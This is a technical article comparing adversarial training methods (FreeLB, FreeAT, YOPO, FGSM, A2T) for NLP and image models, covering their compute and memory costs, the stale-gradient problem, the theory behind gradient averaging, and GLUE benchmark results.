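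In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) measured that TextFooler took 17,268 seconds to attack a BERT classifier on 1,000 IMDB reviews, or about 17 seconds per review. At that rate, attacking their 20,000 training reviews once would take four days. FreeLB's time in the Flooding-X experiment works out to 0.18 seconds per review, including the parameter update. That is around a hundred times faster, though the hardware may have differed.

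Yoo and Qi designed a faster attack, A2T, for use in training. TextFooler ranks words using one query per word, while A2T ranks them all from the gradient of a single pass. This change alone cut TextFooler's time to 8,760 seconds. TextFooler also checks that the meaning has stayed the same with a sentence encoder that can occupy up to 9 GB of graphics memory. A2T uses a smaller encoder, and it took 5,988 seconds in all.

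Even so, Yoo and Qi generated altered versions of only 20% of the training set, which gave a more robust model than larger shares did in their test on IMDB. They also ran the attack once before each epoch instead of before each update, because the attack's extra networks and the model in training wouldn't fit on the same GPU. By the end of an epoch, the model is therefore training on examples that the attack found against an older version of it, whereas FreeLB computes every perturbation against the current weights.

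*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) reports that earlier training on word substitutions used a limited number of examples generated in advance, because the attacks were slow. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (2020) introduced a gradient-based synonym attack about 20 times faster than the previous fastest, and tested it on convolutional and recurrent networks.

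Ivgi and Berant compared the costs of several approaches within one set of experiments. They capped each attack at 1,000 forward computations per text and used both TextFooler and an attack of their own, BFF, which can return to a substitution that it had earlier passed over. The figures are multiples of the time for ordinary fine-tuning:

| Training method | SST-2 | IMDB | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
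| FreeLB | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| 12 random synonym versions of each text | 6.3 | 11.5 | 13.2 |
| TextFooler, run once before retraining | 3.0 | 56.1 | 8.6 |
| TextFooler, run at every training step | 3.9 | 58.0 | 28.1 |
| BFF, run at every training step | 21.1 | 270.7 | 215.9 |

Text length explains much of the difference between the columns. An SST-2 example averaged about nine words, fewer than three of which had permitted synonyms, so there were only about 28 versions to search. An IMDB review had 97 replaceable words and more than 10⁶⁴ versions. FreeLB avoids this growth because its number of passes doesn't depend on text length, although each pass takes longer on a longer text.

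The slower methods produced more robust models. On IMDB, accuracy under attack was 41.2% after fine-tuning, 62.5% after FreeLB, 67.4% with TextFooler at every step and 78.9% with BFF at every step. Switching from FreeLB to TextFooler thus gained about five points. It also multiplied the training time by 15 or more, if FreeLB actually took closer to four times as long as fine-tuning on IMDB.

### Memory, and why the steps must wait for each other

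FreeLB uses hardly more memory than fine-tuning because it processes its perturbed copies one at a time. Ordinary training already has a buffer that can hold the accumulated gradient, so FreeLB adds only the perturbation δ and its gradient. For 32 texts of 128 tokens each, δ in BERT-base has about 3.1 million entries, which take up 13 MB at four bytes each.

Aghajanyan and colleagues nevertheless say that both FreeLB and SMART need much more memory than ordinary fine-tuning. SMART is a related method that penalizes differences between the model's outputs on clean and perturbed embeddings. The claim fits SMART better, because its loss needs both outputs at once.

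FreeLB uses little memory but takes more time, because its K passes have to run one after another. It needs the gradient at δ₀ to compute δ₁, and the gradient at δ₁ to compute δ₂. K graphics cards could process an ordinary batch K times as large in little more than the time of one pass, but they can't process FreeLB's K perturbed copies at the same time. They can still make each pass faster by sharing the texts of the batch.

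Aghajanyan and colleagues proposed R3F, which replaces the ascent steps with random noise and penalizes differences between the model's outputs on clean and noisy embeddings. The noise doesn't depend on any gradient, so the clean and noisy copies can run in parallel. They count R3F as two forward computations and one backward, a third more work than fine-tuning. This is probably too low, because the gradient of such a loss runs back through both copies, which would bring the total to about twice the work of fine-tuning.

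Another way to save time is to reuse perturbations. *ARCH* (Zuo, Liang and colleagues, 2021) computes a new perturbation for each text only once every several epochs. With three ascent steps and a new perturbation every ten epochs, the paper's formula gives an average of 2.2 forward and 1.3 backward computations per batch. The paper reports about 70% less training time than FreeLB and SMART on a translation task and about 50% less on SST-2.

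Storing the perturbations takes a lot of memory, however, because each token needs a whole vector. Zuo and colleagues estimated that this would take about 100 GB for a translation dataset of 4.5 million sentence pairs. They reduced the requirement by storing perturbations for only a small share of the sentences and constructing the rest from the stored perturbations of similar sentences.

### A 2026 team that dropped FreeLB

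The extra passes still affect which method people choose. In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026) describe an entry to a competition in which models had to judge whether a syllogism is logically valid, regardless of how believable its conclusion is. They fine-tuned encoders from the DeBERTa family, a successor to BERT, on GPUs with 16 GB of memory. In the second subtask, the arguments also contained irrelevant premises.

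On the smaller encoder, the team compared two ways of stabilizing a model they had trained to ignore believability. One combined FreeLB with a penalty on differences between the model's raw scores for a simple and a complex wording of the same argument. The other used a similar penalty on the output probabilities (a KL divergence), without FreeLB. Both reached 99.47% accuracy and a ranking score of 57.53 out of 100. The raw-score penalty without FreeLB reached 97.89% accuracy and a ranking score of 45.03. The percentages match a test set of 190 arguments, so FreeLB's apparent benefit in accuracy is one wrong answer instead of four.

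Shaikh and colleagues dropped FreeLB for the larger encoder because it would have multiplied the training time. They kept the KL penalty, and the larger model got every answer right. Memory was already so tight that they had to build each update from ten batches of six arguments, and FreeLB with K = 3 would have turned those ten rounds of computation into thirty. They didn't report a FreeLB run on this encoder, so the decision wasn't based on a worse result.

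The KL penalty also adds computation, because the model has to process every wording it compares. In the multilingual subtask with irrelevant premises, this meant 24 forward passes per example, and the team cut the training data for that configuration to about 4% of the full set.

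## Updating once or after every step: FreeAT and YOPO

FreeLB took the idea of using the parameter gradient from every ascent step from two 2019 methods for image classifiers, FreeAT and YOPO. FreeAT updates the weights after each ascent step. YOPO accumulates the gradients for a single update, as FreeLB does, and adds extra steps to the search for a perturbation that take little compute.

### FreeAT

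Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, proposed running each batch through the model *m* times in a row. Each of these replays has three steps:

1. Run one pass on the images plus the current perturbation, and take the gradients for the weights and for the perturbation.
2. Update the weights at the full learning rate.
3. Move the perturbation of every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and clip the result to between −ε and ε.

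FreeAT sets the perturbation to zero when training begins and never resets it. Each image in a new batch therefore starts with the perturbation computed for an image in the previous batch. Every ascent step has the full size ε, so each entry of the perturbation is always −ε, 0 or ε.

Replaying each batch *m* times would make training *m* times as long, so FreeAT divides the number of epochs by *m*. With *m* = 8, a schedule of 200 epochs becomes 25 epochs with eight passes on each batch, which keeps the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training. This makes FreeAT "free" in a stronger sense than FreeLB, which saves passes only in comparison with PGD training.

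Shafahi and colleagues trained a large convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with 20-step PGD:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| FreeAT, *m* = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| FreeAT, *m* = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| FreeAT, *m* = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| FreeAT, *m* = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
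| PGD training, 7 steps | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

With *m* = 8, FreeAT took about a seventh as long as PGD training and produced a network that was slightly more robust but slightly less accurate on clean images. On ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, FreeAT with *m* = 4 reached 31.8% accuracy under a 100-step attack. PGD training with two steps reached 36.3% but took 3.5 times as long. Using FreeAT on a network with three times as many layers closed most of that gap and still took less time than PGD training on the smaller network.

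FreeAT is awkward to apply to text. Fine-tuning usually lasts only a few epochs, so there are few to cut. Texts also differ in length, so a perturbation with one row per token often won't fit the next text.

### Stale gradients

FreeAT updates the perturbation with a gradient computed on the old weights, but the next pass uses the new weights, so the perturbation may no longer be a good attack. Zhu and colleagues call this the stale-gradient problem, a term from distributed training, where one machine's gradient can arrive after other machines have changed the weights.

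They also make the converse objection, that the new weights do not necessarily minimize the loss at the new perturbation. This objection is weaker because it also applies to PGD training. The real difference is that PGD training and FreeLB hold the weights fixed while searching for each perturbation.

The one-weight model that illustrated FreeLB's update shows how much this can matter. The settings are the same, but the weight now moves after every round:

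| Round | δ | Weight before | *p* | Upward push | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0000 | 0.2689 | 0.2689 | 1.0269 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 1.0269 | 0.3277 | 0.2294 | 1.0498 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1.0498 | 0.3717 | 0.1859 | 1.0684 |

FreeLB's weight ended at 1.0230. Most of the difference from FreeAT's weight arises because FreeLB averages its three pushes while FreeAT applies each in full, not because of staleness. If FreeLB added its pushes, its weight would reach 1.0690, and FreeAT's total change is less than 1% smaller than the change FreeLB would then make. The stale perturbation does no harm here, because lowering δ raises the loss for any positive weight.

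The outcome changes if a weight update reverses the direction in which δ raises the loss. Suppose the weight starts at −0.1 and the learning rate is 1. In the first round, raising δ raises the loss, so the ascent step moves δ to +0.3. The same round's update moves the weight to about 0.42. With a positive weight, a δ of +0.3 lowers the loss to 0.455, compared with 0.503 on the clean input and 0.555 at δ = −0.3. FreeAT would now train on an input that is easier than the clean one. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weight would move only to about −0.05, and a δ of +0.3 would still raise the loss.

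### When staleness matters

For a small update with learning rate τ, the gradient for the perturbation changes by approximately

$$\nabla_\delta L(\theta_{\text{new}},\delta)-\nabla_\delta L(\theta_{\text{old}},\delta)\approx-\tau\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\delta\,\partial\theta}\,\nabla_\theta L$$

The error grows with the learning rate, the size of the weight gradient, and the mixed second derivative, which measures how strongly the best direction of attack depends on the weights. A longer ascent step also increases the error because it moves the perturbation further in the outdated direction, and FreeAT's steps have the full length ε.

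*Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) provides some indirect evidence on learning rates. For each training method, Wong, Rice and Kolter raised the peak learning rate on CIFAR-10 as far as they could without training diverging. The limit was 0.2 for PGD training but only 0.04 for FreeAT. Staleness would explain the difference, but so would the replays themselves, since several updates in a row on one batch push the weights in similar directions and add up to one large step.

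Fine-tuning a language model uses far smaller updates. Zhu and colleagues trained on MRPC with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Adam, the usual optimizer for fine-tuning, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at most. Typical weights are a few hundredths in size, so one update changes them by a few hundredths of a per cent. Many weights change at once, so the combined effect on the gradient could be larger, but it is probably still small.

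The dropout results support the same conclusion. Like a fine-tuning update, a new dropout mask for each pass makes perturbations outdated. The new mask typically switches off a different tenth of the network's internal values, which is a much bigger change than one update, yet FreeLB with new masks still kept roughly half of its gain.

In the GLUE experiments with RoBERTa-large, FreeLB scored higher than FreeAT on all eight tasks with the same step size and number of steps. One of five FreeAT runs on RTE failed to converge, but so did one of five PGD runs on STS-B. On QQP, FreeAT and PGD training both had a median of about 92.5%, compared with 92.6% for FreeLB. PGD training has no stale perturbations, so staleness is unlikely to explain FreeAT's lower score on that task.

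There is also an argument that updating both sides at once is good for the model. *Train simultaneously, generalize better*, as the title of a 2020 paper puts it, is a theoretical result about min-max problems in general. Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024), in *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*, extended the analysis to FreeAT. They proved upper bounds on the gap between robust loss on training data and on test data, for *T* weight updates and *n* training examples:

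$$\text{full inner maximization: } O\!\left(\left(\frac{T}{n}\right)^{a}\right),\qquad \text{FreeAT: } O\!\left(\frac{T^{\,b}}{n}\right)$$

The exponents *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1. With a fixed number of epochs, *T* grows in proportion to *n*, so the bound for full maximization stays constant as the dataset grows, while FreeAT's bound shrinks. This advantage weakens as the ascent steps get longer, because *b* gets closer to 1. The proofs also assume a smooth loss and a decaying learning rate. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that FreeAT has a smaller gap, but Cheng and colleagues did measure smaller gaps for FreeAT in their experiments on images. Their theorem does not cover FreeLB, which doesn't update the weights during the ascent steps.

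### YOPO

YOPO stands for "you only propagate once". Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, derived it from optimal control theory, but the chain rule is enough to explain it. Let *f*₀ be the first layer of the network, so that the perturbation affects the loss only through the output of *f*₀. The gradient for δ is then a product of two parts:

$$\nabla_\delta L=J_0(\delta)^{\top}p,\qquad p=\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_0(x+\delta)}$$

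*J*₀ is the Jacobian of the first layer, a matrix of the rates at which its outputs change with each entry of δ. Computing *J*₀ involves only the first layer, but computing *p* takes a full pass, so YOPO-*m*-*n* computes *p* once and holds it fixed for *n* ascent steps that recompute only the first layer's part. It does this *m* times, with a new *p* each time. It collects a weight gradient after each group of *n* steps, then updates the weights once using the sum of the *m* gradients.

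The search thus takes *m* × *n* ascent steps for what Zhang and colleagues count as *m* full passes. Their formula as printed requires one more full pass, to compute the weight gradient at the last perturbation.

Zhang and colleagues note that FreeAT is essentially YOPO with *n* = 1, except that it updates the weights after every step. FreeLB is even closer to that version of YOPO, because both update the weights only at the end of the batch. The main differences are that FreeLB averages the gradients instead of summing them and trains on the starting perturbation instead of the final one.

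They waited because of momentum, a common addition to gradient descent that carries part of each update over into the next. They warn that overfitting becomes serious if momentum builds up over several adversarial versions of one batch. With the usual momentum setting of 0.9, eight identical gradients in a row would build up to an update 5.7 times as large as one gradient would give. This argument for a single update doesn't depend on staleness.

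On CIFAR-10, with a larger network than the one in the FreeAT table, YOPO-5-3 reached 47.98% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack after 476 minutes of training. FreeAT with *m* = 8 reached 47.00% in 667 minutes, and ten-step PGD training reached 47.04% in 2,713 minutes. YOPO-5-3 makes five or six passes per batch but took only about twice as long as ordinary training, so it must have trained for fewer epochs. Shafahi and colleagues then trained FreeAT on the same architecture with YOPO's batch size and *m* = 10, and got 48.03%. In this comparison, at least, updating after every step produced a model no less robust than updating once did.

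### The linear first layer

Zhu and colleagues object that YOPO's extra steps may add nothing. If the first layer is linear, it computes *A*(*x* + δ) plus a constant, and its Jacobian is the matrix *A* wherever δ happens to be. With *p* held fixed, each of the *n* steps then adds the same vector:

$$\delta\leftarrow\delta+\alpha A^{\top}p\quad\text{(}n\text{ times)}\qquad\Longleftrightarrow\qquad\delta\leftarrow\delta+n\alpha A^{\top}p\quad\text{(once)}$$

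The first layer in the image experiments was a convolution, which is linear. YOPO-5-3 with a step size of 2/255 was therefore equivalent to an accumulated update with five steps of 6/255. Clipping each pixel to a fixed range doesn't change this, since three steps of 2/255 in one direction end at the same point as one step of 6/255.

The objection is correct, but it applies to the explanation for YOPO's results, not to the results themselves. It makes those results evidence that the accumulated update works on images. Zhu and colleagues also point out that the theory behind YOPO requires a loss with continuous second derivatives, a condition that the networks in the experiments did not meet.

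To give the extra steps a chance on text, Zhu and colleagues treated everything up to the output of the first Transformer block as *f*₀. A Transformer block is one of the stacked layers of BERT and RoBERTa, and it is not linear. They took the settings from FreeLB and divided the step size by *n*, so that both methods moved the perturbation equally far in total. These are medians of five runs with RoBERTa-large, with standard deviations in brackets:

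| Method | RTE | CoLA | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB, *K* = 3 | 88.13 (1.21) | 71.12 (0.90) | 91.42 (0.72) |
| YOPO-3-2 | 87.05 (1.36) | 70.40 (0.91) | 90.44 (0.62) |
| YOPO-3-3 | 87.05 (0.20) | 69.91 (1.16) | 90.69 (0.37) |

FreeLB did best on all three tasks, but by small margins. Its lead over YOPO-3-2 on CoLA is smaller than either method's standard deviation, and its lead on RTE is about three correct answers. The comparison also favours FreeLB, because YOPO ran with settings chosen for FreeLB.

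On five other GLUE tasks, Zhu and colleagues did not divide YOPO's step size by *n*, so its perturbation moved *n* times as far per pass. FreeLB's lead over YOPO-3-2 was 0.35 points on SST-2 and at most 0.07 on the rest. They suggest that the larger steps may have narrowed the gap, but these were also different tasks, most of them with far more data, so the step size may not be the reason. They left a full search of the settings for both methods to future work. The results give no reason to add YOPO's extra steps on text, but they don't establish that FreeLB is better than a well-tuned YOPO.

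### One step from a random start

Wong and colleagues questioned whether training on images needs several ascent steps. They saw that FreeAT closely resembles an older single-step method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel once by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. Models trained with FGSM had been easy to attack with PGD, while FreeAT models were more robust. One difference is that FreeAT starts each batch from the perturbation left over from the previous one. There is little reason to expect a perturbation made for one image to be a good start for attacking another, so they guessed that any nonzero start would work.

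They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a 50-step attack and ten random restarts. FGSM training gave 0% accuracy under attack when each perturbation started at zero, 42.4% when it started from the previous batch's perturbation, and 44.0% when it started at random. Lengthening the step to 1.25 times ε raised accuracy to 46.1%, close to FreeAT's 46.2% under the same attack. The method is sensitive to its settings, however. With a step of 2ε, accuracy fell back to 0%, a failure they named catastrophic overfitting.

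FGSM takes two passes per batch, one to find the perturbation and one to train on it, so an epoch costs twice as much as an epoch of ordinary training. It needs far fewer epochs than FreeAT, though. Wong and colleagues gave every method the same two accelerations, lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, and measured the time to reach 45% accuracy under attack:

| Method | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total (minutes) |
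|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 15 | 25.4 | 6.3 |
| FreeAT, *m* = 8 | 80 | 13.1 | 17.4 |
| PGD training, 7 steps | 10 | 104.9 | 17.5 |

The paper's abstract contrasts six minutes for FGSM with ten hours for FreeAT, but most of that difference comes from the accelerations. On equal terms, FGSM is about 2.8 times as fast. Worse for FreeAT, it lost its whole advantage over PGD training because it benefited much less from the new learning-rate schedule. On ImageNet, FGSM and FreeAT were about equally robust at the smaller of two norm bounds (43.4% and 43.3%). FGSM trained in 12 hours and FreeAT in 52, or 39 with lower-precision arithmetic, but FGSM's clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower.

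FreeLB with *K* = 2 is close to FGSM training. Both run one pass at a random start and a second pass one ascent step away. FGSM training uses the first pass only to find the perturbation, while FreeLB also keeps the weight gradient from that pass. The argument that FGSM training is faster than FreeAT therefore doesn't apply to FreeLB with *K* = 2, which Zhu and colleagues used on half of their eight main tasks.

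### FreeAT in 2025 and 2026

Image researchers still use FreeAT, mostly as a baseline or as a way to train robust models with little compute. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) used it to train robust ImageNet versions of 36 architectures, including vision transformers, to test how well attacks built on one model work on another. Robust models kept 48.1% accuracy against attacks built on ordinary models, but only 13.2% against attacks built on other robust models.

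FreeAT has fallen behind other training methods. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reran over twenty fast methods on CIFAR-10 with the same network and training settings, and tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. FreeAT reached 75.2% clean accuracy and 44.3% under attack in 1,979 seconds. N-FGSM, a single-step method with a wider random start, reached 78.6% and 47.8% in slightly less time. PGD training also reached 44.3% under attack, but 50.5% when Pan and Yao averaged the model's weights over the course of training. The higher figure is probably the fairer comparison with FreeAT, because they describe this averaging as standard for all the fast methods.

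The idea of using slightly outdated gradients has lasted better. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) describe a single-step method that adjusts its step size to the curvature of the loss. It estimates the step size from the previous batch, using weights that are one update old. They cite FreeAT as a precedent and argue that each update changes the weights only slightly. A moving average over many batches smooths out the remaining error. On a medical image dataset, SORA kept 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM kept only 1.9%.

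### The four methods compared

In the table below, *K* is the number of ascent steps for PGD training and the number of rounds for FreeLB.

| Method | Passes per batch | Weight updates per batch | Perturbations trained on | Staleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | *K* + 1 | 1 | Only the last, δ_K | None |
| FreeAT | *m*, with the number of epochs divided by *m* | *m* | One per replay, starting with the one left over from the previous batch | Each ascent step uses a gradient from before the latest weight update |
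| YOPO-*m*-*n* | *m* (*m* + 1 by the printed formula), plus *m* × *n* steps through the first layer | 1 | One after each group of *n* steps | None in the weights, but *p* becomes outdated within each group |
| FreeLB | *K* | 1 | δ₀ to δ_{K−1} | None, if all passes share a dropout mask |

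## What the averaged gradient optimizes, and its effect on clean accuracy

FreeLB lowers the average loss over the points its search passes through, not just the loss at the last point. Zhu and colleagues argue that this makes a model more accurate on unaltered text, and they report higher scores on most of the tasks they tried. The theoretical arguments are weak, and the gains are clearest on a few small datasets.

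### An average of worst cases

Zhu and colleagues describe the accumulated update as an approximate way of solving

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(Z,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\ \max_{\delta_t\in\mathcal{I}_t} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\,y\big)\right]$$

𝓘_t is the region within reach after *t* ascent steps, containing every perturbation that is within α*t* of the random start δ₀ and no longer than ε. At *t* = 0 it contains only δ₀, and each later region contains the one before it. The min-max objective, by contrast, takes a single maximum over all perturbations up to length ε.

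The one-weight example has a step size of 0.3 and a norm bound of 0.5, so its three regions are the point 0, the interval from −0.3 to 0.3, and the interval from −0.5 to 0.5. The highest losses in these regions are 0.3133, 0.4032 and 0.4741. FreeLB's objective is the average of these losses, 0.397, and the min-max objective is 0.4741.

The average can't exceed the worst-case loss, because every region lies inside the norm bound. So a low average doesn't guarantee a low worst case. Since losses are never negative, the highest loss in the last region is at most K times the average. But that region can stop well short of ε, as it does with the published settings for SST-2.

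The algorithm solves even this objective only approximately, because each point after the random start comes from a gradient step rather than a true maximization. For *t* = 1, the step reaches the maximum if the loss is linear across the region, which may be nearly true for the short steps in the GLUE settings. Later steps can change direction and end inside the region instead of at its edge.

The update also treats each perturbation as a constant, although δ₁ and all later perturbations depend on the weights through the gradients that produced them. The full derivative has two terms:

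$$\frac{dL}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}+\left(\frac{\partial\delta_t}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial\delta_t}$$

FreeLB, like PGD training, uses only the first term. This is exact for δ₀, which doesn't depend on the weights, and Danskin's theorem would justify it at an exact maximum. For the points in between, leaving out the second term introduces an error of unknown size.

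### A batch K times larger

The "large-batch" in FreeLB's name suggests an argument for better accuracy, which needs three premises:

1. The update equals that of a batch K times as large.
2. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of the gradient.
3. A less noisy gradient leads to a more accurate model.

Zhu and colleagues state only the first, which is exactly true. The second holds for a batch of independent texts, but FreeLB's batch contains K versions of each text. If each of K gradients has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance

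$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\big(1+(K-1)\rho\big)$$

With ρ = 0, three gradients cut the variance to a third. With ρ = 1, they don't reduce it at all.

Hoffer, Ben-Nun and colleagues (2019), in *Augment your batch*, measured such correlations for an image classifier that trained on several altered copies of each picture at once. After five epochs, the median correlation was 0.56 between the gradients from a picture and from a cropped or flipped copy, and about zero between gradients from pictures of different classes. The first figure had fallen to 0.13 by the end of training. At a correlation of 0.56, averaging three copies would cut the gradient's variance only to 71% of a single copy's. FreeLB's copies are probably more alike than cropped pictures, because the random start barely changes the loss and the ascent steps are short.

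*Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error* (2021) describes a more direct test. The test kept the number of different pictures in a batch fixed and added altered copies, as FreeLB does with texts, and the variance of the gradient between batches hardly changed. However, the network was untrained, and even different pictures of one class gave it nearly identical gradients.

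The third premise is also doubtful. Hoffer and colleagues point out that large batches often make a network generalize worse unless someone retunes the learning rate. They see the correlation between copies as an advantage because it avoids part of this problem, while the altered copies still regularize the network. So if FreeLB's extra copies help, it is more likely because they vary the training data than because they enlarge the batch.

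### Invariance and the √T theorem

Zhu and colleagues' main theoretical argument concerns the generalization error, which here means the gap between a model's loss on its training data and its expected loss on new data. It runs as follows:

1. A learning method that is invariant to T transformations of its input can have a generalization error up to √T times smaller than one that is not.
2. FreeLB makes a model invariant to as many as K perturbations of different sizes, while PGD training does so for only one size.
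3. FreeLB could therefore generalize better than PGD training.

Since K was 2 or 3 on GLUE, the factor would be at most 1.4 or 1.7. The first premise comes from Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Generalization Error of Invariant Classifiers*. They start from an upper bound on the generalization error whose main term is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{m}}$$

where *m* is the number of training examples and N is the number of small balls needed to cover all possible inputs. Suppose that the inputs consist of a base set and T transformed copies of it, such as pictures and their shifted versions. An invariant classifier treats all the copies alike, so N only has to count the balls that cover the base set. If the copies lie far apart, covering all of them takes at least T times as many balls, and invariance shrinks this term by a factor of √T or more. For pictures of 16 by 16 pixels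 there are 256 possible shifts, which gives a factor of 16. Rotating a circle by 90 degrees changes nothing, so invariance to that rotation brings no benefit.

FreeLB's perturbations do not meet the theorem's conditions:

| What the theorem requires | What FreeLB does |
|---|---|
| The same T transformations for every input | Each perturbation depends on the text, its label and the current weights |
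| Identical outputs for all copies of an input | Training lowers the loss at K points, but the outputs can still differ |
| Copies that lie far apart | The norm bound keeps the copies close together |
| Copies that are themselves possible inputs | A perturbed embedding generally matches no text |

The most serious conflict is over how long the perturbation should be. The theorem assumes that the classifier's output changes no faster than its input and that it classifies every training example with some minimum margin. A perturbation shorter than the margin then can't change the answer, so invariance to it adds nothing. But FreeLB needs short perturbations because the label has to remain correct.

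The √T factor can also be far too optimistic when a network only learns to be roughly invariant. Sokolić and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with flips and shifts of up to four pixels, plus a penalty for changing its output. If the shifts go in both directions, there are 162 combinations, which gives a predicted factor of nearly 13, but the generalization error shrank only by a factor of 1.5 to 2. They note that the theorem doesn't strictly apply, in part because the comparison network was already partly invariant to shifts.

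The second premise also has a problem, because a model with a low loss at the worst perturbation of length ε or less has a low loss at every shorter one. Exact min-max training would therefore cover all the sizes that FreeLB covers, and the argument works only if PGD searches poorly for the worst perturbation. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work on images, which found that PGD training with few steps leaves the loss strongly curved around the training inputs. A low loss at PGD's final point is then weak evidence of a low loss at the points on the way there, some of which FreeLB trains on. This is a better reason than the theorem to expect a benefit from FreeLB.

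### GLUE scores and the choice of seed

The main experiment fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on eight GLUE tasks, with five random seeds for each method. PGD training and FreeLB used the same step size and number of steps. The table gives median scores on the development sets, with standard deviations in brackets where available. The PGD figures are the rounded ones reprinted in *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019). The score is accuracy, except for CoLA (Matthews correlation) and STS-B (Pearson correlation), both multiplied by 100.

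| Task | Training examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | PGD training | FreeLB | FreeLB's gain over fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 393,000 | 90.2 | 90.5 | 90.61 (0.1) | 0.4 |
| QQP | 364,000 | 92.2 | 92.5 | 92.60 (0.03) | 0.4 |
| QNLI | 108,000 | 94.7 | 94.9 | 94.98 (0.2) | 0.3 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 96.56 (0.3) | 96.4 | 96.79 (0.2) | 0.23 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 67.57 (1.3) | 69.7 | 71.12 (0.9) | 3.55 |
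| STS-B | 7,000 | 92.20 (0.2) | 92.4 | 92.67 (0.08) | 0.47 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 90.69 (0.5) | 90.9 | 91.42 (0.7) | 0.73 |
| RTE | 2,500 | 85.61 (1.7) | 87.4 | 88.13 (1.2) | 2.52 |

FreeLB had the highest median on all eight tasks. Its gain over fine-tuning is about five times the standard error estimated from the spread across seeds on CoLA and STS-B, and nearly three times on RTE. The gains on MRPC and SST-2 are less than twice the standard error, so they could be due to chance. These comparisons treat medians like averages, which slightly overstates the certainty. The three largest tasks have no such comparison because their fine-tuning figures come from RoBERTa's developers, not from new runs.

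PGD training alone achieved more than half of the gain on MNLI, QQP, QNLI, RTE and CoLA. On these tasks, training on perturbed embeddings at all seems to matter more than averaging the gradients over the steps.

The small tasks also have small development sets. RTE's has 277 examples, so FreeLB's gain there amounts to seven more correct answers. Changing only the random seed can have a larger effect. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-large 625 times on each of three small GLUE tasks, varying only the seeds. Their best runs reached 77.3% on RTE and 67.6 on CoLA, compared with the 70.4% and 60.6 that an earlier paper reported for the same model. Some runs failed completely, which makes BERT-large look even less stable. Zhu and colleagues reduce the influence of seeds by reporting medians instead of the best run.

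Zhu and colleagues chose ε, α and K separately for each task, but mostly kept the published settings for ordinary fine-tuning. A better-tuned baseline removes part of FreeLB's gain. Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large without any perturbation, but for longer and with a corrected version of the Adam optimizer, and took medians over ten seeds. Their baseline reached 90.8% on MNLI and 96.9% on SST-2, slightly above FreeLB, and 87.4% on RTE, less than a point below it. FreeLB stayed ahead by 0.5 points on QQP, 2.7 on CoLA and 2.3 on MRPC, although on MRPC the new baseline was worse than Zhu and colleagues' own.

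FreeLB also raised the scores of ALBERT-xxlarge, another successor to BERT, on all eight tasks. The gains ranged from 0.1 points on MNLI and SST-2 to 1.7 on CoLA. The baseline scores again came from the model's developers.

### Hidden test sets

GLUE's organizers keep the test labels secret and score submissions on a server, which makes it harder to tune a model to the test set. FreeLB raised the overall test score of a single BERT-base model from 78.3 to 79.4. For RoBERTa-large, Zhu and colleagues submitted an ensemble of seven models per task. It scored 88.8, and the ensemble from RoBERTa's developers scored 88.5.

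Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated how large a difference each test set can reliably detect. Their threshold is the true gain that a standard significance test would find in 80% of cases. They calculated it for models near the best scores of May 2020, so it suits RoBERTa better than BERT-base, for which the thresholds should be higher. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

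| Task | BERT-base | With FreeLB | RoBERTa ensemble | With FreeLB | Smallest reliably detectable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (matched) | 84.6 | 85.7 | 90.8 | 91.1 | 0.67 |
| QQP | 89.2 | 89.6 | 90.2 | 90.3 | 0.11 |
| QNLI | 90.5 | 91.8 | 98.9 | 98.8 | 0.55 |
| SST-2 | 93.5 | 93.6 | 96.7 | 96.8 | 1.02 |
| MRPC | 84.8 | 83.5 | 89.8 | 90.8 | 1.62 |
| RTE | 66.4 | 70.1 | 88.2 | 88.7 | 1.23 |

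None of the RoBERTa gains clearly exceeds its threshold, but scores improved on seven of GLUE's nine tasks, stayed the same on WNLI and fell slightly on QNLI. If FreeLB had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The BERT-base gains on MNLI, QQP, QNLI and RTE are larger and probably real, although they come from one submitted model. BERT-base's accuracy on MRPC fell by 1.3 points.

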